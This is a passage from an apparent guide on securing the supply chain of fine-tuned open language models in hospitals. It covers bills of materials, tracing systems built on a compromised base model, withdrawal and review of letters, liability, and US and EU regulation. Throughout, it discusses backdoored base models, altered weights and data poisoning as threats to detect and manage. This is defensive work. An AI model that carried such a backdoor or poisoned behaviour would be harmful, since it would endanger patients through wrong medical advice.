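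Friedman and Leiserson recognise that if the vendor keeps the inventory to itself, the hospital has to trust that it exists and is good enough. For a model that writes medical letters, the hospital should ask for the inventory.

### Checking whether the entries are true

A sceptical buyer would be partly right to call a bill of materials mere paperwork, since the vendor can write anything in it. OWASP's guide gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a general knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The score is far outside the interval, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong, but the entry is correctly formatted and could easily pass an automatic format check.

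According to CISA, accuracy and completeness are separate questions that can't be resolved by signing the record. But a hospital can check many of the entries in other ways.

| Entry | How the hospital can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Hash the files again | Nothing about whether the files match, but the files may still be harmful |
| Base model | Compare the vendor's weights with the base model's | Which of several very similar revisions the vendor used |
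| Adapter and merge | Repeat the merge from the saved files | Small rounding differences between machines |
| Quantised copy | Repeat the conversion with the recorded settings | Whether the original already contained a backdoor |
| Test scores | Run the same tests again | Behaviour on cases outside the tests |
| Vendor's clinical dataset | Have an auditor compare its hash and read a sample | Rare bad examples outside the sample |
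| Base model's training data | Usually no way to check | Almost everything |

The check on the base model works because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If the vendor's weights are close to those of Example-8B, the vendor almost certainly started from that model or a close relative. Weights with no resemblance to the claimed base model would be a good reason to stop the purchase.

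Some research tools are designed to make the training record harder to fake. Erfan and colleagues describe several that use special hardware to sign facts about a training run, such as hashes of the dataset and the finished model. The buyer then has to trust the hardware's maker instead of relying only on the vendor's word. These tools would be most useful for the dataset, which the hospital can't normally inspect.

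Even an entry that the hospital can't check has some value, because it commits the vendor to a specific claim. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a difference between the bill of materials and the product can itself be a breach of contract. Signing a false entry is therefore riskier for the vendor than giving a vague answer in a sales meeting.

### Finding every system built on a compromised model

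Suppose Example AI announces that an intruder altered the weights in revision 4be1c7d2. The hospital needs to know which of its systems came from that revision.

If the hospital searched its servers for the hash of the altered weights, 91f0a3c5, it would find nothing, because every later step wrote new weights. It has to search its bills of materials instead, because only the lineage entries connect the file on the server to the altered original.

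1. Find every model whose record lists revision 4be1c7d2 as an ancestor. This gives DischargeDraft 2.1.
2. Find every model that lists DischargeDraft 2.1 as an ancestor. This gives the adapter and the merged model.
3. Repeat until no new models appear. The next round gives the quantised copy, and the one after that gives nothing.
4. List the systems that use any of these models, along with those whose records are too vague to rule out.

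In a hypothetical hospital with five systems, the search might give these results.

| System | Base model in its record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | Example-8B, revision 4be1c7d2 | Affected |
| Clinic letters | Example-8B, revision e17b60aa | Compare the two revisions' file hashes |
| Referral sorting | Example-8B, no revision | Treat as affected until the vendor gives the revision |
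| Replies to patients | Unknown | Ask the vendor |
| Appointment reminders | Another developer's model | Not affected, if the record is correct |

The clinic-letter system needs a closer look because a new revision may change only one file. If revision e17b60aa also contains the altered weights, the hash of the weights will be the same in both revisions, and the system is affected. The vendor could have recorded the missing revision for referral sorting in seconds on the day of the download, but establishing it now could take days.

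An affected system isn't necessarily dangerous, since fine-tuning may have weakened whatever the intruder added. But the hospital now knows which systems to investigate first and can decide whether to withdraw them.

The vendor should run the same search and warn every customer that received DischargeDraft 2.1. For ordinary software, CISA describes security advisories that tools can match against SBOMs automatically, so customers learn whether a flaw affects them and whether a fix is coming. A vendor could send a similar notice about a model if its customers' records use the same identifiers.

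The search also depends on up-to-date records. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every version or update. If the hospital retrained its adapter in September on a newer version of the vendor's model but kept the record from March, the search would check a model the hospital no longer uses.

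## Passing on, updating and withdrawing a fine-tuned model

A warning about a compromised base model reaches a hospital only if each supplier in the chain knows whom to tell. In the discharge-summary case, the vendor has to get a contact at the hospital when it sells the model, and the hospital has to get one at the contractor when it sends the merged weights.

### What to hand over with the model

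| Item | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| The complete model folder, under one signature | Check that the files are the ones the supplier approved |
| The bill of materials | Find out whether the model descends from a compromised one |
| Licence texts and copyright notices | Show that it may use the model and pass it on |
| Test results, with the hash of the file tested | Repeat the tests and compare later versions |
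| Known limits | Decide which patients or tasks to exclude |
| A security contact | Report faults and confirm that a warning is genuine |
| A written promise to send notices | Learn about compromises, serious errors and the end of support |

The test results need to include the hash of the tested file because a supplier may have tested a different file from the one in use. The vendor's results, for example, are for its full-precision weights, not the quantised copy used on the wards.

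Known limits are most useful when they are specific enough for a hospital to act on, such as "not tested on children's letters" rather than "may make mistakes". The contact should be a shared mailbox and a staffed phone line, because a named employee may leave. The promise to send notices should last as long as the hospital runs the model, even if the support contract ends earlier.

A hospital that shares its adapter with a neighbouring hospital becomes a supplier too and must provide the same package. Before sharing, it should consider whether the adapter could leak information about its patients.

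### How licences and notices get lost

Licences offer a way to measure how well these handovers preserve information. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let anyone use, change and redistribute a work, provided they include the licence text and keep the copyright notices.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 supply chains, each from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The chains included 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. The team then selected the chains in which all three parts had a permissive label and checked whether the files supported those labels.

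| Part of the chain | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Most of the information was therefore missing before anyone passed the model on. Prominent organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of them, only seven had both the text and the notice.

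Jewitt and colleagues also traced the few complete notices downstream. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (27.59%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%). The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because many applications probably contain only a line of code that downloads the model, and a developer who doesn't distribute the weights may not have to include the notice.

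The audit didn't measure how often notices are lost between a base model and a fine-tuned one, which is the handover that matters most to the vendor. Notices probably disappear there as well. The audit also covered only models with a traceable history. Of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, 7.1% listed their training datasets and 29.6% named a base model.

Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they are not lawyers, warn that reusing a model without its licence text and notices may fall outside the licence. A developer who labelled a model "Apache-2.0" seems unlikely to sue over a missing text file, but a vendor can reduce the risk with little effort. It should save the model's page and every notice on the day of download, then include them in its own package with the standard licence text.

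### What a contract adds to a free download

The MIT and Apache licences provide a work "as is", without a warranty. A developer who gives a model away on these terms hasn't promised to warn anyone about a break-in, and may not know who downloaded the files. That is reasonable for someone who isn't paid. The hospital has to get such promises from the vendor it pays.

| Question | A clause the hospital could ask for | With a free download |
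|---|---|---|
| Who must report a compromise? | The vendor reports a known or suspected compromise within 24 hours | Nobody has to, so users must follow the news |
| Who may inspect? | The hospital's auditor may examine training records and data, under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone can examine the public files, but has no right to see the rest |
| Who bears the loss? | The vendor pays for the withdrawal, the review of past letters and patients' claims if it caused the fault | Usually the user |

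A vendor may object that it can't cover every loss caused by a flaw in someone else's base model. One compromise is to make the vendor fully liable for the checks it promised to do, such as verifying hashes and running clinical tests, and to share the cost of faults that those checks could not have found. The hospital should also require the vendor to carry insurance, since a bankrupt vendor may not be able to pay what it owes.

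Hospitals should check the vendor's standard contract for indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Such a clause can make the hospital pay for the vendor's mistakes.

### Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

These clauses are part of a wider dispute in the United States. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's biggest physicians' group, published a liability framework for clinical AI in 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment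 is outside their control.

In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for harmful errors.

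This is a lobbying position from a group whose members would benefit from it. It is most convincing for tools whose inputs a doctor can't check. A doctor can compare a discharge summary with the patient's notes, so the case for shielding doctors completely is weaker there. But a hospital that requires doctors to use drafted summaries and gives them a minute to read each one should share the blame for the errors they miss.

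According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. In the discharge-summary case, the hospital can't leave all the monitoring to the vendor, because the vendor has never seen the merged model or the notes it receives.

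Courts have not settled the matter either. In an Alabama case about a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. A hospital that has signed an agreement like the one in Alabama would be unwise to rely on that trend.

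Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warns in Medical Brief that the parties may "point to one another as the party at fault" and may already have shifted liability by contract. This seems plausible when a developer, a vendor, a hospital and a contractor are all involved.

Saved files can help settle such an argument. The hospital can run the notes behind a bad letter several times through each of the vendor's model, the merged model and the quantised copy. If the error appears only after the merge, the hospital's own adapter is the likely cause.

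### Updating to a new base model

Suppose Example AI releases a better base model a year later. The vendor can't simply replace the old weights, because its clinical training is mixed into them.

1. The vendor checks, scans and stores the new base model, then repeats its fine-tuning on the same frozen dataset. Adding new letters at the same time would make it hard to tell whether the letters or the base model caused a change.
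2. The hospital trains a new adapter, because the old one fits only the old weights.
3. The hospital merges the adapter, has the result quantised and signs the complete folder.
4. Doctors compare the old and new versions on the same test cases, plus some new ones.
5. For two weeks, the new model drafts letters that nobody sends. Doctors compare them with the letters that went out.
6. One ward switches to the new model, and the others follow if its letters are good.

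A version that has already passed a regulator's review may need further approval before the switch.

The hospital keeps the old version so that it can roll back, or return to it, if the new one causes trouble. Rolling back requires the old chat template, generation settings and loading software as well as the weights. A quantised copy is small enough that storage is no reason to delete it. Staff should practise the rollback, because an old model may fail to load after a security update to the software.

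The contract should stop the vendor from changing the model, including its chat template, without notice.

### What monitoring could show

Once a model is in use, the hospital can track how many medicines in the notes are missing from the letters, how much doctors edit the drafts and how often family doctors call about mistakes. It should record these figures separately for each ward and model version.

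Suppose the hospital writes 60 letters a day, or 420 a week, and about 1% of drafts normally leave out an important medicine, which is about four a week. If staff investigate whenever they find ten or more in a week, chance alone will cause a false alarm roughly once every two years. If a faulty model triples the rate, they have about an 80% chance of noticing in the first week. But a backdoor that harms one patient a month would hardly affect the count.

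If doctors make fewer edits, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the healthcare safety non-profit ECRI, raised a similar problem with AI-assisted X-rays, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Requiring a clinician to look at each image doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors, because they may only glance at it. For discharge summaries, a hospital could measure how often doctors catch such errors by giving them fictional notes and drafts with known mistakes in training exercises.

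Regular hash checks would reveal a file that someone altered on the hospital's server, but not a base model that was already compromised when the vendor downloaded it.

### Withdrawing the discharge-summary model

Now suppose the vendor forwards Example AI's notice about the altered weights in revision 4be1c7d2.

Security staff first call the vendor on the number in the contract to check that the notice is real. An attacker could send a false one to make the hospital install a malicious "repaired" model, so any replacement also has to go through the usual checks. Meanwhile, other staff search the bills of materials and confirm that the discharge-summary model is affected.

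The hospital should decide in advance who can switch a model off. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding a system immediately, suspending it across a whole unit and bringing it back. The table gives one sensible way to divide these responsibilities in this case.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Ignore a draft and write the letter by hand | Any doctor |
| Suspend the model throughout the hospital | The clinical safety lead on duty, without waiting for a meeting |
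| Return it to service | A senior doctor, a pharmacist and the head of security, together |

AMA advice for health systems also starts with executive accountability, so one named executive should be responsible for the arrangement. Stopping the model should be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary suspension mostly causes delay.

After the safety lead suspends the model, technicians stop it on every server and block it in the internal registry so an automatic restart can't load it again. They keep the files and logs as evidence.

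Doctors then write the letters themselves, using an ordinary form. If each draft used to save ten minutes, writing 60 letters a day now takes doctors an extra ten hours in total. The hospital has to plan for this, since patients who go home without a letter may also come to harm.

Rolling back is safe only if the older version wasn't derived from the altered weights. Otherwise the vendor has to repeat its fine-tuning from a clean revision, and the hospital has to train and test a new adapter, all of which could take weeks.

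### Reviewing past letters

The review should start with the first letter that any affected version drafted, which may date from months before the notice. Ninety days of use would produce 5,400 letters, and reading them all at five minutes each would take 450 hours.

Software can first compare the medicines in each patient's notes with those in the signed letter. Pharmacists then read every letter with a mismatch and every letter that mentions a high-risk medicine such as insulin or a blood thinner. Doctors also read a random sample, but this can't show that the remaining letters are safe. Even if 299 randomly chosen letters contained no serious errors, around 50 of the 5,400 letters could still contain a serious error.

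The hospital can do this review only if it has saved the notes as the model received them, the draft, the signed letter and the model's hash. The signed letter shows whether an error could have reached the patient, and the draft shows whether the model introduced it. If a patient may still be taking the wrong medicines, the hospital should call the patient and the family doctor the same day.

Letters based on the model's drafts may also have entered the training set for the next adapter. The hospital should remove or at least check them before it trains a replacement.

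### Recall and advisory systems

Public systems for warning about faulty AI are at an early stage. ECRI has extended its problem-reporting network for medical devices to cover AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management. It also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use, and is looking for US hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable.

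A shared network could reveal that several hospitals have had the same odd error, which each might have dismissed as a one-off. But a doctor's report will normally name the product rather than its base model, so to recall the model, somebody still has to find out which other products use it.

Hubs can remove a model, as Hugging Face did with the five malicious ones that Malspark found. Removal prevents new downloads from that hub but doesn't affect copies already on hospitals' servers. A hub could also warn people who publish derivatives of a compromised model. It would miss those who never named their base model, and it would have no record of private models like the vendor's.

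The FDA oversees AI that counts as a medical device. The United States has no national governance structure for other AI, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026). A hospital whose drafting tool does not count as a medical device may therefore depend on the vendor's promise to send notices.

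## What the law asks of companies that sell medical AI

The vendor's legal duties depend first on whether its product is a medical device. In the United States, the FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including administrative tools, electronic patient records and some programs that give doctors recommendations and let them review the reasons for themselves. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an article from a health law firm, lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

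A model that only drafts discharge letters for a doctor to check is probably not a medical device under US law. If the vendor added a feature that tells patients how to adjust their insulin at home, the product would very likely be a device, and the vendor would have to get it through FDA review before selling it.

Many companies avoid that step. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". According to a government spokesperson, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI by September 2026, but none that use generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, seems to disagree. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an UpDoc product that includes a language model and that the FDA cleared in December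 2025. The disagreement may only be about what counts as generative AI, because Innolitics also describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Either way, a vendor with a fine-tuned open model has almost no precedent to follow.

### The American rules at a glance

| Rule | Legal force | Whom it binds | What it involves for a third-party model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
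| Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Statute | Companies that apply to sell a device that can connect to the internet | An SBOM that includes open-source software, and a plan for handling vulnerabilities | In force since March 2023 |
| Quality Management System Regulation | Regulation | Device manufacturers | Control of suppliers and checks on what they supply | In force since February 2, 2026 |
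| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendations | Nobody, but it shows what reviewers look for | Support status and a replacement plan for each outside component | Final, February 2026 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft recommendations | Nobody | Origin of the training data and protection against poisoning | Issued as a draft in January 2025 |
| AAMI CR515, a technical report on machine-learning security | Voluntary | Nobody | An analysis of threats, including those from suppliers | Published in 2025, recognised by the FDA |
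| Change control plans | Optional, under a statute | Companies that choose to use one | Advance approval for retraining or other planned changes | Available, with final guidance for AI since August 2025 |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | None | Nobody | Questions about how to oversee such models | Comments closed on October 19, 2026 |

None of these rules apply to an open-model developer who has no role in making the device. The vendor must meet every requirement that concerns the base model.

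### Whether the SBOM duty reaches model weights

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The device only has to be able to connect, so keeping the server offline doesn't exempt the vendor. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, reports that the FDA's detailed security questions have surprised companies whose products have only a USB port for connecting to other devices.

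The company must give the FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. It must also have a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, and processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

It is unclear whether the SBOM has to list model weights. The statute refers to "software components", and under the CISA guidance described earlier, the vendor could leave the weights out. But the weights determine almost everything the product writes, so excluding them would leave a large gap in a law meant to reveal hidden weaknesses. The chat template and any custom Python code belong on the list under any reading of the statute, and it is hard to justify omitting a GGUF file that contains a template.

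Training data is much harder to fit into the statute, because the vendor used it to make the product but doesn't ship it, and the product doesn't need it to run.

The vendor shouldn't rely on this gap, because the other duties in section 524B don't depend on the meaning of "component". If someone could use a backdoor in the base model to change insulin advice, the vendor would struggle to claim reasonable assurance that the device is secure. FDA reviewers can also ask about the model directly. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in their questions about AI products, including how companies control their data and guard against poisoning. The firm sells advice on answering such questions, but it also sees many of them. By listing the weights, with their hash and base model, the vendor can answer some of these questions in advance with little effort.

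### What the cybersecurity guidance adds

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends how companies should design and label secure devices and how they should document them in an application. It replaced a June 2025 version and also covers section 524B. A company may meet the law in another way, but it will usually have to explain why its way is as good.

The guidance recommends listing each component's support status, such as actively maintained or abandoned, and the date when support ends. The developer of an open model may never have promised support, so the vendor would have to state that there is no end date. The vendor should also plan how to update or replace an outside component if its maker stops supporting it. For a language model, that means knowing which other base model could replace it and how long fine-tuning and testing would take.

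The FDA also recommends that companies make SBOM information available to users. This helps hospitals, because the statute only requires companies to give the SBOM to the agency.

### Supplier controls when the supplier is a free download

The FDA's quality system rules govern how manufacturers design, build and check their products, and how they buy from suppliers. Since February 2026, the rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. The standard requires a manufacturer to choose suppliers by set criteria, check what they deliver and keep reviewing their performance, with more effort where the risk is greater.

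The purchasing rules probably apply to a base model even if the vendor got it for free. The old American rule covered products "purchased or otherwise received". ISO 13485 refers only to purchased products, but the FDA has described the two sets of requirements as substantially similar, and it would be strange to exempt a component from all checks because it was free. The vendor also has to show that its whole design works, including the free parts.

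These controls assume a supplier that responds to the vendor's requests, but Example AI doesn't know that the vendor exists. The table shows how the vendor could still meet the purpose of each control.

| Control | With the contractor who quantises the model | With a free base model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the supplier | Send a questionnaire or visit | Confirm who published the files and how they handled past faults |
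| Agree on notice of changes | Put it in the contract | Pin one revision and follow the developer's announcements |
| Check what arrives | Compare hashes with the contractor's signed list | Verify the publisher's signature or hashes, scan the files and test the finished product |
| Review the supplier regularly | Look at errors and late deliveries | Look for reported faults, withdrawn files and signs that maintenance has stopped |

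IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a category called SOUP (software of unknown provenance), which includes generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device. Open-weight models fit this description well. A company that uses SOUP must identify the exact version, specify what the component has to do and review any published list of its known faults. The last step works less well for models, because nobody publishes a list of faults for a set of weights the way developers of software libraries publish lists of bugs. The vendor therefore has to rely mostly on its own tests.

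The vendor should write all this down. Under the new rule, FDA inspectors can read a company's reports on its supplier audits, which the old rule let companies withhold.

### Data poisoning in the draft guidance and CR515

On January 7, 2025, the FDA (2025) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft lists data poisoning as a security risk, alongside attempts to steal a model, extract its training data or trick it with misleading inputs. According to Hogan Lovells, the recommended protections include validating training data, hashing it, controlling who can access it and monitoring the model's performance. These closely match the controls on fine-tuning described earlier, so a vendor that freezes and hashes its clinical letters already has much of the evidence a reviewer might want.

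The draft's advice is harder to follow for the base model. It recommends that a company starting from a pretrained model identify the model's training data and explain how it obtained the model. The company can easily document the download, but usually only the model's developer knows the training data. An honest applicant would say so and rely on tests of the finished product, though such tests can miss a backdoor. The draft doesn't solve this problem, and guidance for device makers probably couldn't.

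The draft's future is also uncertain. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will finish if it has the resources. That fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026, so a vendor should check the FDA's website for a final version before citing the draft.

AAMI CR515 is a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which writes technical standards for health technology. It adds material on machine learning to the association's existing standard for managing security risks. The report describes 15 kinds of threat to a machine-learning device, including poisoned data, altered model parameters, and compromised libraries and other third-party components. It also links each risk to patient safety, which suits the insulin feature because a poisoned model that doubles a dose could kill someone.

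Because the FDA recognizes CR515, a company can use the report's approach and expect reviewers to be familiar with it, though recognition doesn't make it compulsory. The list of 15 threats is probably the easiest place for a small vendor to start, because the vendor can record which check addresses each one. A backdoor learned during the base model's original training would be one of the harder threats to match with a check.

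### Changing the model after authorisation

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterward. The manufacturer generally has to submit a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This fits poorly with AI products, because companies expect to improve them regularly.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company modify a device without applying to the FDA again for each change. The company describes in its original application the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what effect it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes, provided that the device remains safe and effective. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. The FDA listed guidance for devices in general among its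 priorities for fiscal year 2026.

The table gives a plausible reading of how these rules would treat four changes to the insulin product. The FDA decides each case on its details.

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer letters, with the same base model and the same tests | A good candidate for a plan |
| Moving to a new base model | Difficult to describe in advance, so it may need a new application |
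| Installing a security fix that doesn't affect the model's output | Usually only internal records |
| Replacing compromised weights with clean ones | More than a security fix, because the output will change |

The last row could cause trouble in an emergency. The FDA normally lets companies install pure security fixes without a new application, but new weights also change the medical advice, so a vendor that knows its model is compromised might still need the agency's approval before selling the repaired one. The vendor could stop the product immediately. If it did so to reduce a risk to health, it would have to report that to the FDA within ten working days. A good plan would include an emergency replacement that uses an alternative base model the vendor has already tested.

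Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully in advance. An open model has an advantage here because the vendor decides when the weights change.

### The FDA's questions about foundation models

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper, with 26 questions, on devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. It imposes no requirements on vendors, and a vendor that expects them soon is mistaken. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019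 and the main guidance years later.

The paper suggests judging risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics reports that advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive. As Covington points out, the paper doesn't settle which tools count as devices, so it won't help the vendor decide whether a plain drafting tool is one.

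Much of the paper concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt for particular products. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists limited visibility into third-party models among the risks the paper discusses. The FDA would evaluate the final product as its users will encounter it, "not the foundation model standing alone". For the discharge-summary model, this would mean testing the quantised file with its actual chat template. Scores from the full-precision weights wouldn't be enough, and the developer's own benchmark results would fall even further short.

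In Question 24, the FDA asks how a device company should detect changes that the foundation model's developer makes, and whether contracts or technical controls could help. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for managing changes range from keeping internal records to getting FDA authorisation beforehand. In 2024, Innolitics suggested that companies repeat a performance test every night in case a cloud provider replaces the model without notice.

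Comparing a hash works better for downloaded weights, though it can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* also mentions that monitoring after a product goes on sale may have to cover the underlying foundation model. For an open model, that would largely mean following what other users and researchers discover about it.

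The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of the product and one group of patients. This is a fair argument for ordinary errors but a much weaker one for a backdoor, which may stay hidden during months of monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the trade will happen easily. The FDA has made a similar offer for other devices but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

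### How a master file would work for an open model

The paper's most relevant idea for supply chains is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A master file is a confidential file that a supplier sends directly to the FDA. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it in MedTech Dive to the files the agency accepts for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell its customers how it makes them, but the FDA needs to know before it approves a drug that comes in one.

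For a closed foundation model, the process would work like this:

1. The developer sends the FDA information such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures and a promise to announce updates.
2. A device company asks the developer for permission to refer to the file.
3. The company refers to it in its own application.
4. FDA reviewers read the file, but the company doesn't see it.
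5. The company still has to show that its own device is safe and effective, since the file doesn't approve the model for any medical use.

Now suppose the vendor uses Example-8B. Example AI isn't selling anything to the vendor and may have no staff who deal with the FDA. If it files nothing, the vendor has nothing to refer to. Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises that even commercial developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and that the agency asks in question 25 what would make the files useful. A closed developer might file to win healthcare customers, but Example AI would be filing for the benefit of companies it doesn't know.

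A single filing could still work if the developer were willing to make it and let anyone refer to it. The file would have to list the hashes of the weights it covers, or a reviewer couldn't tell whether it described the vendor's revision or a later one with the same name. It wouldn't cover changes made after the release, such as the vendor's fine-tuning or the contractor's quantisation.

A cloud company that offers Example-8B in its catalogue might be able to file instead, because the FDA's idea includes platform providers as well as developers. The company could submit its scan results, hashes and benchmark tests, which would save every vendor from repeating that work. But it doesn't know what Example AI trained the model on, which is the hardest information to get elsewhere.

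For an open model, publishing documentation is probably better than submitting a confidential master file to the FDA. The architecture is already public, anyone can run the benchmarks, and the vendor controls the updates. If Example AI were willing to describe its training data, it could do so on the model's page, where the vendor, the hospital and outside researchers could all read it. Only the FDA would see a master file. A master file makes sense when a developer won't publish the information but will share it with a regulator, which may well be true of some companies that release their weights but keep their data secret.

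### What people told the FDA

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are in the best position to evaluate their tools.

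This is convincing for a product that one company designs, trains and sells. With an open model, "the maker" could mean Example AI, which knows the training data but not the medical use, or the vendor, for which the reverse is true. Existing law makes the vendor responsible, which seems right, since the vendor chose the model and is the one making money from the device.

Business groups worry more about excessive regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a product's risk by its independence and consequences, but asks for clear criteria and worked examples because similar products could otherwise be treated differently. The Chamber doesn't want the new risk grid to become a second classification system, and it urges the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before applying the grid. It also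 wants tests of specific clinical tasks instead of claims about general competence.

The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, so it has an interest in keeping the burden on both low. Still, its preference for testing specific tasks fits the results of Yang and colleagues, whose poisoned models did well on general medical exams.

### The European rules at a glance

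A vendor that sells the same product in the European Union faces more binding law, though some of it doesn't apply yet.

| Rule | Legal force | Whom it binds | What it involves for a third-party model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Binding in every member state | Device manufacturers | Supplier control, secure development and testing of the whole device | Applies since May 2021 |
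| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Binding | Companies that put such systems on the market | Protection against poisoned data and poisoned pretrained models | For medical devices, from August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Model developers, and anyone who modifies a model on a very large scale | A public summary of training data, even for open models | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
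| European Commission's guidelines on those models | Interpretation, not binding | Nobody, but the Commission follows them | The one-third-of-compute test | Published in July 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Manufacturers of most other software and connected products | Checks on outside components, and an SBOM | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026, the rest from December 11, 2027 |

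### The Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation holds the manufacturer responsible for the complete device. The vendor is the manufacturer of the insulin product because it sells the device under its own name. Example AI is not a manufacturer because it never intended its model for a medical purpose.

Several of the regulation's general requirements apply to language models, although it doesn't mention them. The vendor must develop software according to the state of the art, which includes managing risks, securing the product and testing it. Its quality system must cover how it selects and controls suppliers. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner when someone dies.

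Software that provides information for treatment decisions falls into class IIa or higher, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. Bad insulin advice can kill, so this product would be in one of the top classes. The vendor would need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to inspect devices. A notified body may also visit a manufacturer's suppliers. Visiting the developer of a free model on another continent is hardly realistic, so the inspectors would probably concentrate on the vendor's records of how it chose, checked and tested the base model.

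The status of a plain drafting tool is less certain in Europe. Software that only stores or transmits patient records isn't a device, but software that produces new medical information about a patient can be. Software that summarizes records seems to fall between the two, because the model selects what to include. A product that the FDA doesn't regulate may therefore still fall under the European regulation.

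### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

An AI medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body must assess it. The insulin product would therefore be high-risk. The duties for high-risk medical devices were due to start in August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to August 2, 2028. The duties start earlier, on December 2, 2027, for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes software used to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

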